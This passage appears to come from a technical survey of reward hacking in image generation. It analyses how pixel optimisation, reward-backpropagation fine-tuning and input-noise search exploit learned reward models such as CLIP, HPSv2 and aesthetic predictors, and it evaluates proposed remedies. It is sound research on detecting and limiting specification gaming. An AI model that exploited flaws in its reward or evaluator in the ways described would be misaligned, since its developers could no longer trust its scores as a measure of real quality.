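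### Where an unrestrained search ends

Together these results suggest that the high-scoring region is so extensive that an unconstrained search nearly always ends off the data manifold. Part of the region lies close to any random image, and that part consists of noise. Natural images make up a tiny share of the space, and nothing in particular directs the gradient toward them. Starting from a photograph doesn't solve the problem, because the region is about as close to a photograph as to noise. The search can end at the same photograph with a little adversarial noise added.

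This claim applies when pixels can change freely. Restricting the updates can change the outcome even without a generator. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also maximised CLIP similarity, but wrote the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and optimised all the layers at once. Any image is still possible, but gradient steps favour large, smooth structures over pixel-level noise. They also shifted the image randomly and added noise at each step, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. Ordinary pixel ascent on CLIP produced noise, while their method produced recognisable volcanoes and winter streets, with about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural images.

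The high-scoring region therefore contains recognisable pictures as well as noise, and which of these the optimiser finds depends largely on how it moves. Searching only over the input noise of a frozen generator restricts the optimiser in the same way, but much more tightly. One can run a comparable test on language reward models by starting from random tokens.

Images can still exploit CLIP once the noise is gone, because CLIP gives a high score to a picture with the caption written in it. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep words out of their images. A photograph of a sign that says "volcano" could be real, but it isn't what someone who asked for a volcano wanted.

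## Fine-tuning an image generator through its reward model

Optimising pixels freely usually produces noise that the reward model rates highly, but developers rarely do this. They want a generator that makes better images for any prompt, so they pass the reward gradient back through the sampler and adjust the generator's weights. The best-known methods, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, date from 2023. They improve images at first. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people rated AlignProp's images as better quality than the original Stable Diffusion's 79.2 per cent of the time. With more training, the reward score often keeps rising while the images get worse.

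### How the gradient reaches the weights

A diffusion sampler uses the same weights at every step. With fifty steps S₁ to S₅₀ and a decoder D, the derivative of the score with respect to the weights is therefore a sum of fifty terms:

∂r/∂w = Σₜ Wₜᵀ Sₜ₊₁′ᵀ … S₅₀′ᵀ D′ᵀ g.

Here Wₜ is the derivative of step t's output with respect to the weights, and a prime marks a derivative with respect to the input. In the last step's term, the reward gradient g passes back through only the decoder, while in the first step's term it also passes through the other forty-nine steps. The three methods differ mainly in which terms they keep.

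ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps one term from a random late step. They chose the range by predicting the clean image at each of forty steps and scoring the predictions with ImageReward. Up to step 15 every prediction scored badly, and only from about step 30 did the scores separate good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore works as follows:

1. Run the sampler without recording gradients until a random step between 30 and 40.
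2. Take that step with gradients recorded, and jump straight to a prediction of the clean image.
3. Score the prediction, and pass the reward gradient back through that one step into the weights.
4. Also train on real captioned images in the ordinary way, which slows overfitting to the reward.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which runs all fifty sampling steps and scores the finished image. The full version keeps every term of the gradient, while DRaFT-1 keeps only the last term and DRaFT-10 keeps the last ten. AlignProp also scores the finished image, but for each update it randomly chooses how many terms to keep, from 0 to 50.

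Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that keeping all the terms of the gradient would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. Both DRaFT and AlignProp therefore freeze the original weights, train a small set of added ones called LoRA weights, and recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. AlignProp trains 800,000 weights instead of 800 million and uses 15 gigabytes of memory.

Researchers disagree about how many sampling steps the gradient should pass through. Xu and colleagues found that training through only the last step was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues got good results from last-step training, which they call DRaFT-1. It reached an HPSv2 score of 0.347, against 0.303 for training through every step and 0.270 for the original model. They found that the gradient grows explosively as it passes through more steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues, by contrast,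 got the lowest score with one step and the highest with a random number of steps. The teams used different training settings, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

### One update moves every image

A pixel attack leaves all other images as they were, but a weight update doesn't. Write K(z) for the generator's weight derivatives at input noise z. A training step of size η on the image from z also changes the image from any other noise z′, by approximately

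η K(z′) K(z)ᵀ g(z).

Training adds up such changes over thousands of prompts and noise samples. The effects of a pattern that raises some images' scores and lowers others' tend to cancel, while those of a pattern that raises nearly every score accumulate. This suggests that fine-tuning should favour shared features such as colour, texture and composition over the image-specific noise of a pixel attack.

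Consistent with this, a generator that Clark and colleagues trained on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, also applied the learned style to city skylines and spaceships. The training also affected earlier sampling steps, although DRaFT-1 computes its gradient only at the last one. The new weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

Clark and colleagues also trained a generator to fool a classifier, which allows a direct comparison with pixel attacks. The prompt asked for a mouse, a dog or a bear, and the reward was the probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "cat". A pixel attack can usually raise that probability with a change too small to see. The trained generator instead produced animals that mostly kept their shapes but had cat-like textures. These images are much closer to natural photographs than static is, though they are not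 natural themselves. Training had shifted the set of images the generator could produce in a direction that people can recognise.

### Repeated images and reward-specific styles

The most commonly reported failure is a loss of variety. When Clark and colleagues maximised the aesthetic score, the images improved and then became near copies of one another. Dropout, which randomly disabled 95 per cent of the aesthetic predictor's units during training, didn't prevent this. Rewarding differences between images made them more varied but also overly stylised. With all fifty terms in the gradient, AlignProp was producing the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. *You Only Look One Step* (2025), which uses an approximation of the gradient that needs less computation, also reports a loss of variety, most noticeable with aesthetic scores.

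Other failures depend on the reward. Training with HPSv2 shifted Clark and colleagues' generator towards colourful, less photographic pictures, and a model trained on human preferences added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a stick figure. Training on CLIP similarity raised the CLIP score, but image quality fell after many steps. The clearest case of fine texture came from rewarding images for being hard to compress as JPEG files. Too much training on this reward filled the images with high-frequency patterns and gave an octopus more than eight arms. The reward is a fixed formula, so the failure doesn't come from a learned model's errors, but it shows that weight updates can move a generator's output far from ordinary pictures.

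The results also depend on which denoising steps the training covers. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the new weights for ten steps at a time and found that early steps mostly determined an image's content and late steps its fine detail. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), training only on late steps significantly increased the rate of reward hacking, probably because PickScore favours smooth images. Leaving out the early steps also led to oversaturated colours and visible artefacts.

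Sometimes the generator learns a style because it never samples the prompted content during training. *DiffExp* (2025) describes a prompt for a bicycle where none of the sampled images contained one. The reward gradient could still raise the score by changing the style, so fine-tuning changed the style without adding a bicycle.

Early stopping is a common remedy. *DiT-Air* (2025) used it after HPSv2 gave very high scores to some poor images.

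### Collapse without an error in the reward model

Clark and colleagues regard collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that it is inevitable under any reward unless something else restrains the training. The methods above maximise the average score,

E[r(x)] = ∫ p(x) r(x) dx,

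where p is the distribution of the generator's images for a given prompt. An average can't exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest score only if every image achieves it. If one image scores best, the optimal generator therefore produces that image every time. Suppose that three images score 9.0, 8.9 and 8.9. Producing them equally often gives an average of 8.93, so the optimiser drops two excellent images to gain 0.07.

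The argument also explains why dropout failed. Averaging the predictor over the random choices of disabled units gives another reward function, which has its own highest-scoring image.

Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking, but their proof doesn't depend on the reward model being wrong. Even if the model matched human judgement perfectly, the optimal generator would repeat the single highest-scoring image. Users would probably dislike the repetition, but a reward that rates images one at a time can't penalize it. The proof also doesn't show whether the highest-scoring image lies on the manifold of natural images. For CLIP similarity, which noise can raise to twice the level of a good photograph, that image is probably far off the manifold, but for another reward it could be a beautiful painting.

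The result applies to a generator that can produce any distribution. Real fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network and stops after a limited number of steps, so it may never approach the maximum. The proof also implies a collapse to one image per prompt, and that image can differ between prompts. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so the same image maximizes it for every prompt. With a reward that does depend on the prompt, a collapse to a single image across all prompts would need another cause, such as unstable training.

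A standard way to restrain fine-tuning is to subtract λ times the KL divergence from the reward. The KL divergence measures how much the new generator's distribution differs from the original's. With this penalty, the exact optimum is the reward-tilted distribution that guidance methods aim for. In practice, developers penalise the squared difference between the old and new networks' noise predictions. It is hard to choose λ, because a value that suits one model can fail on another. Jena and colleagues got good images from the larger model SDXL at λ = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value.

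Clark and colleagues preferred to multiply the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the generator partway back to the original. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, this scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Jena and colleagues found that scaling did better than the KL penalty for generators trained on PickScore, but worse for those trained on HPSv2.

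The paper's own method uses the original network in the early steps and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned one. This brought back the variety in poses and backgrounds while keeping most of the new style, so lost variety and changed style seem to be partly separate problems. The new style also had drawbacks, since the fine-tuned models had lower CLIP scores than the originals and often produced plausible but cartoonish images when the prompt asked for a photo.

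### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack in which the generator plays the attacker. They suggest that a reward model is least reliable where a tiny change to the image causes a large change in the score. Their measure of this sharpness is

S₁ = E[ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with the minimum over all ε shorter than ρ.

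It gives the average drop in score at the worst point within a distance ρ of each image. Finding that point exactly would be slow, so they take one step of length ρ against the gradient:

S₁ ≈ E[ r(x) − r(x − ρg/‖g‖) ].

To test this, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness along with two scorers not used in training. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. As predicted, the held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper.

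These correlations come from measurements taken during training, and any two quantities that drift in opposite directions over that time will be negatively correlated. We therefore can't conclude from them that sharpness causes the loss of quality. The held-out judges are also imperfect, and PickScore and HPSv2 both derive from CLIP.

Kim and Sim's remedy is to train on a flattened reward, the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image. Each update has three parts:

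1. Find the small change to the generator's weights that lowers the score fastest, and generate the image with the changed weights.
2. Move the image a distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score fastest.
3. Score the result, and use its gradient to update the original weights.

An image then gets a high reward only if its neighbours also score well. The reward model needs no retraining. The table gives the reported results on prompts from the Human Preference Dataset (HPD). HPSv2.1 is a later version of the HPSv2 reward used in training.

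| | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

With plain AlignProp, HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. But ImageReward also rose, so PickScore and ImageReward give conflicting evidence about whether the images got worse. With flattening, all three scores improved.

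If flattening mainly removes an exploit, it should lower the training score, HPSv2.1, or leave it about the same, but the score rose by a further 7.09 points. Flattening may have made AlignProp's training more stable as well as harder to exploit. The AlignProp baseline may also have been weak, since plain ReFL beat even the flattened version on every score, whereas people in Prabhudesai and colleagues' study had preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's.

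The gains for ReFL are smaller and probably more typical. DRTune, another gradient method, also improved with flattening, though the paper gives its final ImageReward score as 1.452 in one place and 0.903 in another. Seventeen people compared images from the larger models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and preferred the look of those made with flattening 57 to 65 per cent of the time. Kim and Sim describe this comparison as supporting evidence, too small for firm conclusions.

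### Sharpness doesn't reveal the direction

Off-manifold exploitation is a plausible but unproven explanation for these results. It is plausible because adversarial perturbations of classifiers mostly leave the manifold, and the neighbourhood here is tiny. Kim and Sim's best value of ρ was 0.01. If that is the total length of the change to a 512 by 512 colour image, each colour value changes by about 0.00001 on average, far too little to see.

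For such small steps, however, S₁ is approximately ρ times the average length of the reward gradient. A large S₁ could so come from the gradient's tangent part or its normal part, and the study doesn't measure the two separately. A tangent version of S₁ would allow only changes ε that the original generator can make by slightly changing its input noise.

Flattening doesn't reliably block off-manifold exploits either. In the earlier example, the data lie on the line x₂ = 0 and the learned reward is x₁ + 3x₂. The reward's gradient has length √10 everywhere, so flattening the reward in image space subtracts the constant ρ√10 from every score. The gradient is still (1, 3), and the optimiser leaves the line as before. Flattening changes the search only where the slope varies. It could also remove a narrow peak that lies along the manifold, so its success with image generators doesn't show whether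 their exploits were on or off the manifold.

The collapse to one pleasing picture is even harder to explain with this account, because a broad, flat maximum would attract the generator just as surely as a sharp one. Jena and colleagues' proof also applies to the flattened reward.

### Distance from the original generator

Several recent studies measure how far fine-tuning moves a generator's outputs, usually with the Fréchet distance. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and the distance compares the mean and spread of two sets of vectors. For a single feature with a Gaussian distribution it is

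(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The result is called FID when the vectors come from a network named Inception.

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) computes FID between the fine-tuned and original models for each prompt, and its comparisons include ReFL and DRaFT. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) adds a second distance based on DINOv2 vectors. It compares models only at equal reward, because hacking worsens during training and a less-trained model would otherwise look safer.

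Fine-tuning can move a generator's outputs far from those of the original model. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 by reinforcement learning with a method designed to preserve variety, but the resulting images covered only 18 or 6 per cent of the original model's range and had an FID of 36 or 45 from its outputs, depending on the reward. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method improved reward and variety over other fine-tuning methods but slightly increased the FID, so more variety doesn't always mean less drift.

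FID also can't distinguish a collapse from a change of style. Suppose a feature of the original images has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that keeps the mean but collapses to a standard deviation of 0.1 has an FID of 0.81 on this feature, and so does one that keeps the standard deviation but shifts the mean to 0.9. Jena and colleagues therefore proposed a spectral distance, which compares only the spread of the original and generated images. It is zero for the shifted generator and large for the collapsed one.

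All these distances use the original generator's outputs as the reference distribution, so a large value doesn't mean that the images have left the manifold of natural images. A generator that improved by no longer drawing six-fingered hands would also move away from its original outputs. A drop in a held-out score doesn't necessarily mean that the images have become less natural either. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), training on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image matches its prompt, raised the CLIP score but slightly lowered PickScore late in training. The paper attributes this to GenEval favouring simple, unambiguous pictures, while PickScore also rewards beauty.

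## Optimising the input noise of a frozen image generator

Fine-tuning changes a generator's weights, which can move its outputs far from the original ones. One precaution is to freeze the weights and search only for a better input noise. The original generator makes every image in this search from some noise, so the search seems unable to leave the generator's distribution.

Strictly speaking, optimising the input noise cannot move a frozen generator's output outside the support of its own distribution, because a Gaussian gives every noise vector a positive density. This guarantee is weak, because the search can reach noise that random sampling almost never produces. Training hardly ever covers such noise, so the generator's output there can be as bad as any network's output on unfamiliar input.

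### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this search in detail in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) runs the whole sampler, scores the finished image, passes the reward gradient back to the noise, changes the noise slightly and starts again. Guidance, by contrast, acts during a single run of the sampler.

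They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of its fifty steps, and optimised all of that noise along with the starting noise. This gave the optimiser about fifty times as many numbers to adjust, and the reward rose much faster than when they optimised the starting noise alone.

Even with the weights frozen, optimising the noise for about five minutes per image raised the average aesthetic score from 5.367 to 8.587, close to the 8.940 that AlignProp reached after roughly twelve hours of fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also prove that every sufficiently small gradient step raises the average reward, unless the gradient is zero. The theorem concerns only the reward, so it holds even when the images are getting worse.

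They distinguish two types of reward hacking. In the first, the reward function has a shortcut that lets optimised images score highly while remaining barely distinguishable from the generator's ordinary samples. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the images leave the support of the pretrained distribution. The two types correspond roughly to on-manifold and off-manifold exploits, with the generator's original outputs as the reference distribution. The paper studies only the out-of-distribution type.

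A toy generator shows it clearly. Its training data fill a ring in the plane, between radius 0.8 and radius 1.2, and the reward is

r(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)².

The reward peaks at (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. The best point on the ring is near (0.85, 0.85) and scores about −0.61. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring, even though the network's weights were frozen.

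An ideal denoiser would have kept the samples within the ring's outer edge. The last step of the standard sampler outputs the denoiser's prediction of the clean point, and an ideal prediction is an average of points on the ring. Such an average can fall in the hole in the middle but never beyond the outer edge. The samples got past that edge only because the trained network makes errors and the optimiser found noise that triggers them. The reward contains no mistake in this example, so the optimiser was exploiting the generator.

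### Noise that a Gaussian almost never produces

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the optimised noise drifting into regions of very low probability. Such drift is easy to miss with a high-dimensional Gaussian, because a region can have high density but very low probability. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the vector of all zeros, yet nearly every random draw has a length within about 2 of 128. A draw close to zero essentially never happens, because the region around zero has so little volume.

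To detect such noise, they cut the vector into m short pieces z₁, …, zₘ of k numbers each, usually with k = 2, and compute two quantities:

M₁ = ‖ (1/m) Σ zᵢ ‖,  M₂ = ‖ (1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I ‖.

M₁ is the length of the average piece, which should be near zero. M₂ measures how far the pieces' covariance is from the identity matrix I, which is the covariance of independent numbers with variance 1. Standard inequalities then bound the probability that a Gaussian draw would give values at least this large:

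p₁ = min(1, 2 exp(−mM₁²/2k)),
p₂ = min(1, 2 exp(−ma²/2)), where a = max(0, √(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m)).

The paper's first version has "max" in place of each "min", which would make both bounds useless. With 16,384 numbers and k = 2, there are 8,192 pieces, and the bounds are as follows.

| Noise vector | M₁ | p₁ | M₂ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary random draw | about 0.01 | 1 | about 0.02 | 1 |
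| The same draw with 0.1 added to every number | about 0.14 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | about 0.03 | 1 |
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 | below 10⁻²⁸⁰ |
| Each number written twice in a row | about 0.01 | 1 | about 1 | below 10⁻²⁸⁰ |

Adding 0.1 to every number in the noise vector gives a vector that a Gaussian would practically never produce, even though the change is small compared with a typical number's size of about 1. A gradient that pushes every number in the same direction can easily make this change.

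DNO's regularised version adds the two bounds to the objective:

maximise r(G(z)) + γ E[ log p₁ + log p₂ ].

Both logarithms are zero for ordinary noise, so the penalty applies only once the noise becomes atypical. The expectation is over random reorderings of the numbers in z, which are all equally likely under a Gaussian.

However, the reordering can hide repeated numbers. In the table's last row, the test detects them only because equal numbers sit in the same piece. A random shuffle separates nearly all of them, and the vector then passes. A low bound is therefore strong evidence that the noise is abnormal, but a high bound doesn't show that it is normal.

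In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) found that the generator FLUX made visibly worse pictures from noise whose individual numbers had the right distribution but formed a pattern. They also tested how well several penalties could move a checkerboard pattern towards ordinary noise. Penalties on the noise vector's length, or on the distribution of its individual numbers, still left strong checkerboard artefacts after 10,000 steps. DNO's penalty did better, but some structure remained in the noise and the image had unnatural textures.

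Hwang and colleagues' own penalty also compares the strength of the different frequencies in the noise vector with what is expected of Gaussian noise. It gave a clean picture in about a fiftieth of the time DNO's penalty took. But they point out that a low value of this penalty doesn't guarantee Gaussian noise either.

### Brightness and learned rewards

Tang and colleagues tested their explanation on a reward that conflicts with the prompt. They rewarded brightness, the average of all pixel values, with prompts that asked for black animals, and in a second version rewarded darkness with prompts that asked for white ones. During optimisation, the probability bounds and two measures of how well the image matched the prompt fell sharply. With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly and the animals were much more likely to keep their colour.

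With the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore, the noise drifted much more slowly and the penalty made less difference. Still, optimising the aesthetic score without the penalty lowered HPSv2 and PickScore, and adding the penalty prevented this.

Brightness may be an unusually bad case because its gradient is the same at every pixel. If the decoder and the denoising steps roughly preserve that uniformity, the updates add up and shift the mean of the noise, as in the table's second row. A learned reward's gradient varies across the image. The direct conflict with the prompt probably also made drift worse. Whatever the reason, results for brightness shouldn't be used as a substitute for results on learned reward models.

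The scores can be unreliable even when the noise drifts slowly. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, the aesthetic score reached 10.68. The ratings it is meant to predict stop at 10, so that score is at least 0.68 too high, whatever the picture looks like.

The predictor can score an image above 10, the top of its scale, because it is a linear function of the CLIP vector with no cap, as *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) explains. Even scores of 6.5 or more are rare. Only 625,000 of 2.37 billion captioned web images, or about one in 3,800, reach that level. The optimiser had therefore pushed the score far above those of nearly all real images. A score above 10 proves that the reward model was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the image was on or off the manifold. The image could have been badly distorted, or it could have been a lovely picture that deserved an 8.

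Tang and colleagues did find a sign that the aesthetic predictor works badly away from ordinary images. They treated the predictor as a black box that returns a score but no gradient, and estimated the gradient by making small random changes and measuring how the score changed. Adding these changes directly to the pixels worked poorly, which they attribute to the predictor working only on proper images. Adding them to the input noise and letting the generator turn them into changes to the image worked much better. To first order, the estimate made this way is proportional to JJᵀg, the same change that a gradient step on the noise makes to the image, so it contains only changes that the generator can make.

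### A white duck for "black duck"

The paper's best-known illustration of out-of-distribution reward hacking starts from a picture of a black duck. After 50 gradient steps to increase brightness, the duck is white. The prompt is still "black duck", so the image has left the distribution the generator is supposed to produce for that prompt.

If the generator produces a white duck for the prompt "black duck", the image may still be on the manifold of natural images, because white ducks exist and the same generator would produce a similar picture for the prompt "white duck". The image has a very low probability under p(x | "black duck") but may be quite ordinary under p(x), the distribution over all prompts. If so, it is on-manifold but off-distribution for its prompt.

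Tang and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold exploitation. They measure how far images are out of distribution with the CLIP score and a second image–text matching score, both of which compare the image with the prompt. A realistic photograph of a white duck would score badly on both if the prompt described something else. Their test of the noise can't distinguish the two cases either, because improbable noise can still produce a plausible image, and ordinary noise can produce a hand with six fingers.

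A reward that also checks the prompt would penalise the white duck but might not penalise strange textures. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), which searches for noise that brings back concepts a model was supposed to have forgotten, likewise treats artefacts and images that don't match the prompt as different results of optimising a single reward. It combines several rewards with a penalty on the noise.

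Optimising brightness harder can produce both failures, with images that do not match the prompt and barely resemble photographs. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran DNO for 50 steps with its penalty switched on. For brightness, they show an overly white, unrealistic image. The darkness results were almost completely black and omitted the white cat the prompt asked for.

Users sometimes want images unlike the generator's usual outputs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't produce pure black or white backgrounds from a prompt alone, and developers previously needed special fine-tuning to get them. DNO with its penalty produced them from the frozen model. These images are outside the generator's original distribution, but a product photographer would see nothing wrong with them.

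### MIRA's penalty on the image

Zhai and colleagues argue that a penalty on the noise can't solve the problem, because two nearly identical noise vectors can produce very different images. Their Proposition 1 states that closeness in noise space doesn't imply closeness between the resulting image distributions.

The proof uses a one-dimensional toy sampler. Each step multiplies the current value by θ, which is larger than 1, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². For many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting values z₁ and z₂ approaches

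(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / 2σ².

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 for θ = 2 and about 50 for θ = 100, so no single limit on noise distance works for every generator. But for any particular generator of this kind, the divergence shrinks to zero as the two starting values approach each other. The proof therefore shows that a noise penalty needs tuning to the generator, not that it must fail. Zhai and colleagues support their argument more directly with pairs of real images that differ markedly after tiny changes to the noise.

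Their method, MIRA, penalises the change in the output. Ideally the penalty would be the KL divergence between the images that could follow from the optimised noise z and those that could follow from the original noise z₀. Nobody can compute this for real images, so MIRA uses a stand-in. Let S be the sum, over all the denoising steps, of σₜ²‖s(xₜ)‖², where s is the diffusion model's score at the intermediate image xₜ and σₜ² is that step's noise variance. Let S₀ be the same sum for the original noise. The search then minimises

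−r(x) + β(S₀ − S),

with β setting the strength of the penalty.

This stand-in is rather loose. A KL divergence is never negative, but S₀ − S can be, and the formula then gives the search a bonus for increasing S. The stand-in also depends on the intermediate noisy images rather than directly on the finished one. Zhai and colleagues say they have not analysed how tight it is.

To measure drift, they compared the optimised images with 900 reference images that the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from 45 animal prompts. The CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on CLIP vectors, was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. In a study with 100 participants, people also preferred MIRA's images, which won 80.30 per cent of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Both methods had optimised the images in this study for the aesthetic score.

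The difference in scores complicates this result. The table shows results for optimising the aesthetic score and for the simpler method of generating 50 ordinary images and keeping the highest-scoring one. The last column gives GPT-4o's comparison of each method's images with the original model's.

| | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Preferred to the original model's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.367 | not reported | – |
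| DNO | 9.044 | 22.959 | 42.22% |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 25.964 | 60.00% |
| Best of 50 ordinary samples | 6.111 | 24.070 | 55.55% |

DNO had by far the highest aesthetic score, but GPT-4o preferred the unoptimised images to DNO's. This is good evidence of reward hacking, although GPT-4o was also instructed to favour natural lighting and avoid overly vibrant colours. In one example, DNO was prompted for a fly and produced a high-scoring image without one. The aesthetic predictor can't penalise this omission because it doesn't use the prompt.

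But MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, against 3.68 for DNO. A search that stops early also drifts less, so the gap in CMMD doesn't by itself show that MIRA finds better images at a given reward. Some link between CMMD and the aesthetic score is unavoidable, because both are computed from CLIP vectors and a large change in the score requires a change in the vector. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary samples, without optimising the noise, gave a higher score than MIRA in about a third of the time.

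The brightness results are more convincing. MIRA achieved 87 per cent of DNO's increase in brightness, so the two searches increased the reward by similar amounts, yet GPT-4o still preferred MIRA's images 78 per cent of the time on the simple animal prompts. For darkness, the corresponding figures were 84 and 64 per cent. In both cases, the penalty seems to change which images the search finds as well as how much it increases the reward.

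The advantage was also smaller on a larger generator with a different reward. When the researchers optimised HPSv2 on SDXL, people preferred MIRA to DNO 55.75 per cent of the time. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, people preferred MIRA to ReNO 63.35 per cent of the time. ReNO is an earlier method that penalises only the length of the noise vector.

Zhai and colleagues offer another sign of reward hacking, but it is harder to interpret. As they increased the number of sampling steps, DNO's aesthetic score rose steadily while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. With this sampler, each extra step adds another noise vector for the search to adjust, and that alone could raise the score, whether or not the images got worse.

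### One noise vector and the whole distribution

Proposition 1 seems to contradict a theorem in *Noise Hypernetworks*, which trains a small network to adjust the input noise of a frozen generator. If q is the distribution of the adjusted noise and p is the original Gaussian, then

KL(images from q ‖ images from p) ≤ KL(q ‖ p).

This is the data-processing inequality, which holds for any fixed generator, however erratic. Noise distributions that are close therefore produce image distributions that are close, though the inequality doesn't guarantee the same for individual samples.

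Both results can be true because they concern different things. If a method replaces each noise vector with another ordinary Gaussian draw, every image changes completely but the distribution of images stays the same. A method could also replace every noise vector with the same ordinary draw. That vector would pass any test for abnormal noise, yet the generator would make only one image. DNO's penalty is computed on one noise vector at a time, so it can't detect this loss of variety.

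Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, build on the distributional version. Their network predicts a correction μ for each noise vector. They scale it by η, add random noise of standard deviation σ, and restore the vector's original length. They prove that the KL divergence from the Gaussian is then at most

η² E‖μ‖² / 2σ²,

so penalising the size of the corrections also limits the change in the images. In their experiments the method raised the target rewards while largely preserving quality and variety.

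Suppose the generator makes a white duck for the prompt "black duck" once in a million samples. For it to make one every time, the divergence must be at least 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. *Noise Hypernetworks* approximates the divergence as half the average squared length of the adjustment, so the inequality does not rule this out once the adjustments have length 5.3, about 4 per cent of the length of a Stable Diffusion noise vector. The inequality is correct, but a search that hardly moves the noise can still end at a very rare image.

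### Gradients through a diffusion purifier

Work on defending classifiers provides independent evidence. In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to a suspicious image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the result. The usual argument for this defence is that the diffusion model projects the image onto the manifold of natural images, which should remove an off-manifold perturbation.

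Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, dispute this. They prove that when an attacker passes the classifier's gradient back through the purifier, the attack effectively steers the diffusion model, so that the model's own outputs become adversarial. They describe this as if the attack changed the model's weights, but the weights stay fixed, as in noise optimisation, and only the input changes. Earlier studies found the defence much stronger, which Kassis and colleagues attribute partly to gradient errors and partly to testing only one random purification of each attacked image. When they computed the gradients accurately and tested several purifications of each image, the defence failed on most images.

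The attacker in this setting has less control than DNO does. It can change only the image that enters the purifier, while the purifier draws its own random noise. Steering the output should be easier with a search that also chooses the noise.

The result shows that putting a diffusion model between the optimiser and the evaluator doesn't guarantee that the evaluator is reliable on the outputs. It is weaker evidence that those outputs lie off the natural manifold, because the experiments count the classifier's mistakes and don't measure the distance to natural images. The classifiers were right on most unattacked images after purification, so outputs that they usually misclassify can't be typical samples. Those outputs could still be rare points on the manifold, like the errors that a search found on the two spheres.

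## Plausible images with defects that reward models miss

A frozen generator can produce a six-fingered hand from ordinary noise, so a penalty on unusual noise can't prevent it. The reward model has to give the defective image a lower score. Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models do this, and their results are the best evidence that image reward models make errors on images close to the data.

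### Four rewards, the same defects

They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that builds a picture out of discrete tokens, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run used one of four rewards:

- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and the detector together

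The HPSv2 run produced oversaturated pictures and placed objects less accurately over time. Its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000. The detector and ORM runs produced simple pictures of the requested objects with less varied backgrounds. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated. Images had structural defects under all four rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

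Hong and colleagues describe these defects as a loophole that the generator exploits, but their measurements don't show that training made the defects more common. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model rates how faithful images are to reality, every trained generator stayed within 0.03 of the original's score (0.764 for the small version and 0.869 for the large one). GPT-4o's realism ratings rose under every reward for the small version, while for the large one they rose under ORM and fell under HPSv2 and the detector.

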